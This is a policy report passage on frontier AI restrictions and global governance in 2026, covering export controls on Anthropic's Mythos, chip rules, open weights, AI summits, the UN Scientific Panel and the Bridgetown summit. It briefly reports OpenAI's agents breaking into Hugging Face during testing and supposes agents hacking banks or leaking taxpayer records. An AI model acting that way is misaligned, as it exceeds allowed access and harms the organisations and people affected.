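*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the government approved those partners itself.

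In practice, the order cut off Americans as well as foreigners in June. But the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American, and Anthropic still needed to coordinate with Washington over its foreign partners. Indian technology leaders described the order as a wake-up call about relying on foreign models, according to *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026).

Such an order can also affect organisations that have never dealt with the developer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to stop foreign users from reaching a controlled model through software built on it. A hospital in Lagos, for example, could suddenly lose its appointment system without having known which model it used. For a country that uses AI but does not develop it, a sudden cut-off is a more immediate danger than slower AI development.

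### Controls on chips

The order applied export controls to a finished model, whereas the United States had mostly used them for hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, chiefly to limit China's military and its most advanced AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a much wider rule. It would have let eighteen allies buy chips freely, while most other countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Switzerland, would have faced a general limit of about 50,000 advanced chips each. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

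The limit would have mattered to India or the Gulf states, which can afford more chips than it allowed, but it would have made almost no difference to Malawi, since orders of up to about 1,700 chips were exempt. Africa has 18% of the world's people but under 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*. The main reasons are a lack of money and electricity, which lifting every export control would not change.

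Restrictions could still harm poorer countries indirectly. Many of them use Chinese models, and controls that slow Chinese developers also slow improvements to the models those countries can get for free. But the controls might make those countries safer if the controls delay a dangerous model that a careless company would otherwise release. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

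The New York Times story noted that AI has no equivalent of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. People who want one usually have in mind a bargain like the treaty's. Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help from the states that had it, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

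The promise of restraint has held up best. In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. The promise of access has a mixed record. The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped many poor countries with radiotherapy and crop breeding. But in 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters then formed a group to tighten their controls. The promise of disarmament has been kept least. All five powers still have nuclear weapons, although the world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, mostly through deals between Washington and Moscow.

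Pakistan, like India, never joined the treaty and built a bomb. In 2008 the exporters' group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with such countries, but it has never exempted Pakistan. That history may partly explain why Dar was quick to suspect a club that sets rules for others.

An AI treaty with the same bargain would be harder to keep. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Enriching uranium for a bomb takes visible work beyond what a power station needs, whereas the skill that lets Mythos repair a bank's software also lets it break in. Companies own the leading models, so a state could promise access only if it were willing to compel them to provide it. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are scarce and inspectors could count them, although smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of them into China.

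The advantage also lasts a much shorter time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. A treaty that took five years to negotiate would come too late to share out any one model, but it could set rules for how companies and governments handle each new one.

Under the treaty, poorer countries gave up weapons at once in return for vague promises about access and disarmament. In an AI agreement, they would do better to get access first, or at least on a fixed date.

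### Downloading a model instead

Excluded countries can download an open-weight model, such as one of the leading Chinese ones, an option that had no equivalent with nuclear weapons. If a bank runs the model on its own machines, no foreign government can switch it off, and the bank's code stays in the building. That would address the fears of the Indian firms that Kawale and Panda interviewed, which were that using a foreign model might expose their systems or break rules on keeping data in the country.

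There is some evidence that these models are useful for defence. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, was one of the weaker models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. But those flaws were fairly simple, so the test does not show that Kimi could match Mythos, whose abilities are on a different scale.

The case against open weights is that criminals can download them too. They can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and no company can monitor how they use it or cut them off. If a developer released the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, attackers and defenders everywhere would get it on the same day. The countries with the fewest people to install security patches would probably suffer most, and these are largely the countries open release is supposed to help.

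Which side is right depends on how fast a country can use the model to defend itself. A bank that can find and fix its security flaws within a week may well be safer with an open model, even if criminals have it too, but a bank that takes three months would be safer if nobody had it. Both arguments are weaker for ordinary uses. A downloaded model that helps a nurse in Zambia read test results adds very little to the danger of cyberattacks, and an American order cannot take it away from her.

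### Conditions for fair restriction

The leaders who signed the Finland–Norway call said that stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access. Restricting frontier AI could meet that standard if several conditions held, and the events of 2026 are early evidence of how far it does.

| Condition | Evidence that it holds | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions end when the danger does | A published test for ending them | A safeguarded release after nine weeks, but no such test for Mythos itself |
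| Applicants know the criteria and can appeal | Applications, refusals and waiting times by country | No public figures |
| Repairs and warnings reach those without access | How quickly banks in poorer countries install urgent repairs | No public figures |
| Every region has trusted defenders with access | A team in each region that can search software for many organisations | India is the only country in the Global South named so far |
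| Users get notice of a cut-off | A minimum notice period in contracts and export rules | None in June |
| The leaders accept limits as well | Outside inspection of how they use unreleased models | Voluntary tests, mainly by the American and British governments |

The fourth condition conflicts most with security, because every new user is another possible source of a leak. In April Anthropic was already investigating a report that unauthorised people had gained access to a version of Mythos. If each organisation had a one-in-1,000 chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 18% with 200 organisations and 86% with 2,000. But the partners do not hold the model itself, so Anthropic can cut off someone who steals a password.

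Anthropic has said it wants to extend Glasswing to many more countries, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need such tools. Starting with a few regional teams would be safer. A team in Nairobi, for example, could search the software of banks across East Africa for vulnerabilities. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the countries that want it most have no way to impose it. Barbados has gone further, asking for the power to cut off dangerous models.

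The next restricted model will be a better test than Mythos if researchers prepare for it. They could choose a few hundred banks, hospitals and power companies in countries with and without access, and count the unfixed serious flaws in each one's systems when the restriction begins and again when similar models become public. If the number falls at about the same rate in both groups, the protection extends to countries outside the programme. If it falls only among those with access, Dar will have been right about that model, whatever its developer intended.

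## Whether wider participation has changed the priorities

Poorer countries would have a better chance of fair terms if they helped to write the rules for advanced AI, but until recently most had no part in writing them. In its September 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (available from Digital Watch), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, most of them in the Global South, were party to none of the initiatives, and only seven were party to all.

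UN Geneva (2025) pointed out that the seven countries that had joined every initiative were all developed ones. The choice of initiatives guaranteed this, because one was a statement by G7 ministers, which no other country could have joined. The list also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Nearly every country had a say in those, so including them would have cut the number of countries that had joined none from 118 to almost zero.

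Still, the UN texts were mostly general principles, while the seven initiatives included the first summits at which governments pressed frontier companies about safety. The figure of 118 is a fair measure of how many countries missed those discussions, but it is now out of date. Some of those countries, such as Cambodia and Djibouti, had already signed a summit statement in Paris when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) repeated the figure in July 2026, citing the UN's trade and development agency.

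### What four summits agreed

Governments held four large AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. Each produced a declaration, and none of the declarations is legally binding.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What the text stressed | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley (Britain), November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | Joint research and a shared report on the science |
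| Seoul (South Korea, with Britain), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second text, without China | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Safety frameworks from 16 companies, and a network of safety institutes |
| Paris (France, with India), February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | Access, market concentration, jobs, energy use | A public-interest AI foundation that started with $400 million |
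| Delhi (India), February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Access, skills, growth and public services | Voluntary schemes for sharing AI tools, and company promises on usage data and languages |

At least nine of the 28 countries that signed the declaration at the first summit, at Bletchley, were in the Global South: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. The summit was therefore less exclusive than its critics sometimes suggest, but these countries' presence did little to change its emphasis. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and addressed poorer countries mainly in a passage on capacity-building. Resilience Intel (2023) pointed out that they never clearly said that all countries should develop advanced AI. The British government had chosen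 the topics, and all four round tables on risk were about frontier AI.

Seoul fits less well with the view that participation drives the agenda. The leaders' declaration put innovation and inclusion beside safety for the first time, although fewer leaders signed than before and all ten signatory countries were rich.

The Paris summit had a broader agenda and a wider range of participants. The signatories wrote about digital divides, the market power of a few firms, AI's effect on work and its energy use, but did not repeat the warning about catastrophe. Britain refused to sign, partly because its government thought the text contained too little on national security. The Delhi summit, the first of these summits in the Global South, went further in the same direction. Its signatories wanted AI to be secure and trustworthy, but relied on voluntary industry measures to achieve this.

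Scientific work on safety continued throughout. The UK government presented the first full International AI Safety Report as a basis for the discussions in Paris. The second edition came out two weeks before the Delhi summit and involved more than 100 experts, according to Vietnam Investment Review (2026). Delegates in Delhi therefore had a long, up-to-date account of loss of control, but they put little of it in the declaration.

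### Why "safety" became "impact"

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit, and India the AI Impact Summit. A change in American policy seems the obvious explanation for the different names. Three weeks after Donald Trump took office, Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

But France had settled on its theme well before that. ITPro's *UK to host AI Safety Summit in San Francisco*, published in September 2024, already described a French "Action Summit" that would cover openness, governance, workplaces and culture. The American election was more than a month away, and the Biden administration was preparing to host the safety institutes.

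American policy probably had more effect on the Delhi text. The United States signed the declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris, and it would have been unlikely to sign if the text had placed firm duties on developers. At the Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. If India, as host, wanted the American signature, it had good reason to keep the safety passages mild.

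The hosts' own interests fit the whole series better, since each summit was about something the host government hoped to be good at. Britain is home to Google DeepMind and wanted to lead the world on AI safety. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. In Delhi, two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, each announced plans to spend $100 billion or more, largely on data centres and the energy to run them.

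It is harder to separate what the Global South wants from what India wants. Ministers from poorer countries ask at the UN for access to AI, skills and better public services, so the Delhi summit did reflect a widely held view. But India also hopes to supply AI to other developing countries, and a summit about spreading the technology suits that aim. A summit in Nairobi might have spent more time on the people who label data, and one in Kinshasa might have spent more on cobalt mining.

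The agenda first widened in Seoul and Paris, under rich hosts, rather than as more poorer countries joined, which suggests that demands from poorer countries did not drive the change from the start. India's part in running the Paris summit may explain some of the widening there. Poorer countries seem to have pushed for a wider agenda after South Korea and France had already begun to widen it for their own reasons.

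### The Scientific Panel

The UN is a better test of whether wider participation changes priorities, because no single host sets its agenda. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 members could take part in drafting it. They gave the Dialogue seven themes, and only one was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The others were capacity gaps, AI's social and cultural effects, the compatibility of national rules, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source AI.

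Guterres picked the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity, according to Mila, the Quebec institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

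Eight of the Panel's 40 members are from African countries, which is about Africa's share of the world's people. Europe, with about 9% of the world's people, has 12 members if Russia counts as European. India and Pakistan, which together have more than a fifth of the world's people, have one member each. Counting members by nationality also slightly overstates the geographic spread. Adji Bousso Dieng, whom the Panel lists under Senegal, works at Princeton, and Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, works at Dalhousie University in Canada. Both may well know more about AI in West Africa than most of their North American colleagues, but they are not there to see it every day.

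The Panel's preliminary report, which it published on 1 July 2026, covers seven domains:

- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and farming
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Panel mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good rules but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

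Concern about catastrophic risk remained after the membership changed. The Panel wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. Ressa shared this concern with the Panel's Canadian co-chair. According to the United Nations, she said at the launch that the risks to societies, to security and to "our species" were too high.

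Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the Panel cites repeatedly. A sceptic could see this continuity as existing concerns simply moving to a larger committee, but the other 39 members could have objected, and many of them work on quite different subjects, such as African languages, medical imaging and children's rights.

They added a lot. The table compares the Bletchley declaration with the Panel's report and with what is known of the summit in Barbados that November.

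| Concern | Bletchley, 2023 | Scientific Panel, July 2026 | Bridgetown, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Central | A main risk | A main risk |
| Poor performance in most languages | Absent | A main finding | A main subject |
| Countries unable to build or test AI | A passage on capacity-building | A main finding | A main subject |
| Mining and data labelling | Absent | A gap in the evidence | Absent from published accounts |
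| Military AI | Absent | Outside the mandate | Outside the agenda |

The new material sometimes changes what a familiar risk looks like. For example, the Panel points out that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and local languages, and that safeguards designed for other payment methods and languages may not catch it. The Panel also treats the lack of capacity as a safety problem. A country that relies on foreign models may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards.

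The report gives more space to benefits than a safety summit would. For example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Panel attributes this success partly to an existing care network that could treat the patients the system identified.

A more varied group of authors still has to work with the existing research, which the Panel says comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places. On jobs, the report cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. An official in Burkina Faso can learn little from either result about how AI will affect jobs in Ouagadougou, where most people work informally. The workers who label data in Nairobi appear only in a list of supply-chain matters that need further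 investigation.

Military AI is missing for a different reason. The resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue limits both to civilian matters, so the Panel could not discuss autonomous weapons, or chemical and biological risks where they concern armed forces. Mohamed and colleagues complained in 2020 about the neglect of conflict zones in poor countries. Six years later, a process open to every government has left out military AI. Governments have a separate UN process on autonomous weapons, but people in Sudan would probably put AI in warfare near the top of any list of AI risks.

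The Panel also did not rank its seven domains, so its longer list does not establish a new order of priority. Its members offered "broad consensus" without each having to endorse every point. Fudan University, in Shanghai, praised how much experts from different countries had agreed on so quickly, but agreement is easier to reach when nothing has to be ranked last. A government that could fund only one new AI programme would find good reasons in the report for several, and little help in choosing between them.

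### The Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with 163 delegations. According to allAfrica, Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, since all of them belong to the General Assembly, which passed its first resolutions on AI in 2024. He may have been using the same list of initiatives from which 118 countries were counted as absent. If so, all but seven of those countries came to Geneva.

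The Dialogue brought the largest change in attendance covered in this report. It may be the only AI meeting of the year that a small foreign ministry has a right to attend. The summits are by invitation, and the Panel called them and similar gatherings "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The Panel suggested a permanent UN platform as one promising option. A UN body could be expected to favour this, but the suggestion is reasonable given who was missing from earlier meetings.

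A seat in Geneva lets a country speak but doesn't oblige anyone to respond, and two days divided equally among 163 delegations would give each only a few minutes. The two campaign coalitions behind the July joint statement wanted much more. They asked the Dialogue to deliver an AI "paradigm" led by the Global South, according to the Association for Progressive Communications, which published the statement.

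Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argues that governments already have a roadmap for dealing with AI's risks, so lack of agreement on what to do may not be the main obstacle. According to the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the Panel's first full annual report will inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. That will be the next chance to see whether governments have used the roadmap.

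### Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The word "safety" returned to the title of a large international meeting, this time at the invitation of a small island state. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and organisers expected Chinese experts to attend.

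Guterres called at the summit for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could put these into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses.

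The UN chief asked for the framework "within the next year", according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). But the call he announced on behalf of the summit asked member states only to begin discussions. His term ends on 31 December, so nearly all the work of meeting his deadline will fall to a successor, whom governments had not yet chosen.

In their Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, participants asked governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. They also supported an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finland–Norway call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

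The most practical proposal was for shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. Suppose that 15 Caribbean governments each need 50 of these chips for three weeks a year to test and adapt AI systems. If every government bought its own, they would need 750 chips, which would sit idle for 49 weeks a year. If they took turns, 50 chips would be enough, and these would be in use for 45 weeks. The same pool could serve a farming ministry adapting a model and a regulator testing one.

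A shared pool would improve both access and safety, as would the local-language tests that Guterres and the Panel recommended. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued more generally that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Her argument is sound for testing and incident response, but less convincing for use alone, since a country that adopts more AI without being able to test it becomes more exposed to its risks.

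Some speakers stressed either the spread of AI or its safety. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread more quickly in the Global South. Microsoft would sell much of the AI that spread there. Guterres came closer to calling for a limit on developers when he said that models must not advance faster than people's ability to control their safety. Enforcing that literally would slow the leading companies a great deal.

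### Mottley's kill switch

During a public conversation with Guterres, Mottley said that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said that the buyer's ability to stop using the product had to be "a condition of the sale".

Such a switch would protect Barbados from systems it had bought. If a tax office's AI agent started sending taxpayers' records to strangers, officials could shut it down within minutes instead of waiting for someone in California to answer. But the switch would not stop an agent that attacked a Barbadian bank from a server abroad, because nobody in Barbados would be the agent's customer. In that case, Mottley's other demand, compensation, matters more, but no international court exists to award it.

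Her proposal is almost the reverse of what happened in June, when an order from Washington led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Barbados itself would have the power to switch off a model and would decide when to use it. Officials would still hesitate if hospitals or ports relied on the model, so the power would be much more useful to a government with a tested fallback.

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company that disliked the condition could easily do without the sale. But when the country restructured its debts in 2018 and 2019, it persuaded creditors to accept clauses that let it suspend payments after a natural disaster. Mottley then campaigned for other lenders to offer these clauses, and the World Bank announced in 2023 that it would do so for vulnerable countries. A kill-switch clause could spread the same way if several governments bought AI together,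 or if a large buyer such as the EU adopted it first.

Macron proposed using market access more directly. In a video message to the summit, he said companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security from earlier in November, before entering a market. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. France could pursue this through the EU, a market of 450 million people that few companies would give up. Barbados has a much smaller market, so it would need its neighbours to set the same condition.

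### What is binding and what is funded

The Bridgetown meeting produced nothing binding. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said beforehand that the proposed framework was "not a treaty" and not regulation, but something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure, as Global Issues reported. The organisers had not planned a negotiated text either. Governments could easily attend and agree because they took on no obligations, which also makes it easy for them to do nothing afterwards.

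The rules that bind frontier developers come from places with large markets or large AI companies, mainly the EU and California. Poorer countries had no vote on these rules but may still benefit from them, since people in Barbados can also read a safety plan that a company has to publish in California. However, neither set of rules requires companies to test models in Swahili, so a Kenyan official who wants that testing has to ask a company to do it voluntarily or write it into a contract.

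Funding is just as uncertain. At the Delhi summit, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. Nine months later, the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building was still a proposal. The full $3 billion, split equally among the G77's 134 members, would give each about $22 million. Britain gave its AI institute an initial £100 million, roughly six times as much. Shared institutes and regional chip pools would make the money go much further, which is another reason to prefer them.

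The Bridgetown proposal for the pools has no published budget. Participants wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to provide the chips together, but such arrangements often stall when each waits for the others. Pledges would be a much better sign of changed priorities than more declarations, because money spent on a pool in the Caribbean can't be spent elsewhere.

The two countries that matter most have accepted discussion but few limits. China signed at Bletchley, Paris and Delhi. It has promoted capacity-building at the UN for years, so this part of the Bridgetown agenda requires little of it. The United States did not block the resolution that created the Panel, but it voted against appointing the Panel's members. It signed in Delhi, then rejected international controls at the Security Council in September. That month Trump brought technology executives together to sign an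 agreement mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

The Next Web reported in November that the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories of Macron's Paris Call. Institutions in those two countries produced 94 of the world's 107 notable new AI models in 2025, according to the count the Panel cites. A framework that neither government enforces would leave nearly all frontier development unchanged.

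### Whether companies behave differently

The Seoul summit, where most of the pressure came from rich countries, had the clearest effect on companies. Sixteen companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

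The deadline for the promise was the Paris summit of February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks that month. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, so the Seoul summit did not prompt those, but the timing of the later ones suggests that it pushed slower companies to catch up. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, according to METR, an American group that evaluates AI models.

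The Panel points out that developers still define their own thresholds in these frameworks, without standard tests or outside verification. It also found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument in use around the world, few of which include a way to measure whether they work. OpenAI was one of the sixteen companies in Seoul, and two years later its agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. OpenAI's framework may have prevented something worse, but people outside the company can't easily tell.

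The Bridgetown summit is too recent to judge in the same way. Anthropic announced a week later that it was delaying the training of its next model, but the summit probably had little influence on that decision, because Amodei had already called for slower development in September, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

Of the promises companies have made, those from the Delhi summit, on usage data and tests in more languages, are the easiest for poorer countries to check. Anthropic began publishing usage figures by country five months before that summit, so another edition would be little evidence that the summit changed its conduct. If companies that had never released such figures began to do so, or if several published safety results in Swahili and Telugu alongside their English ones, that would be a change in conduct that began at a summit in the Global South.
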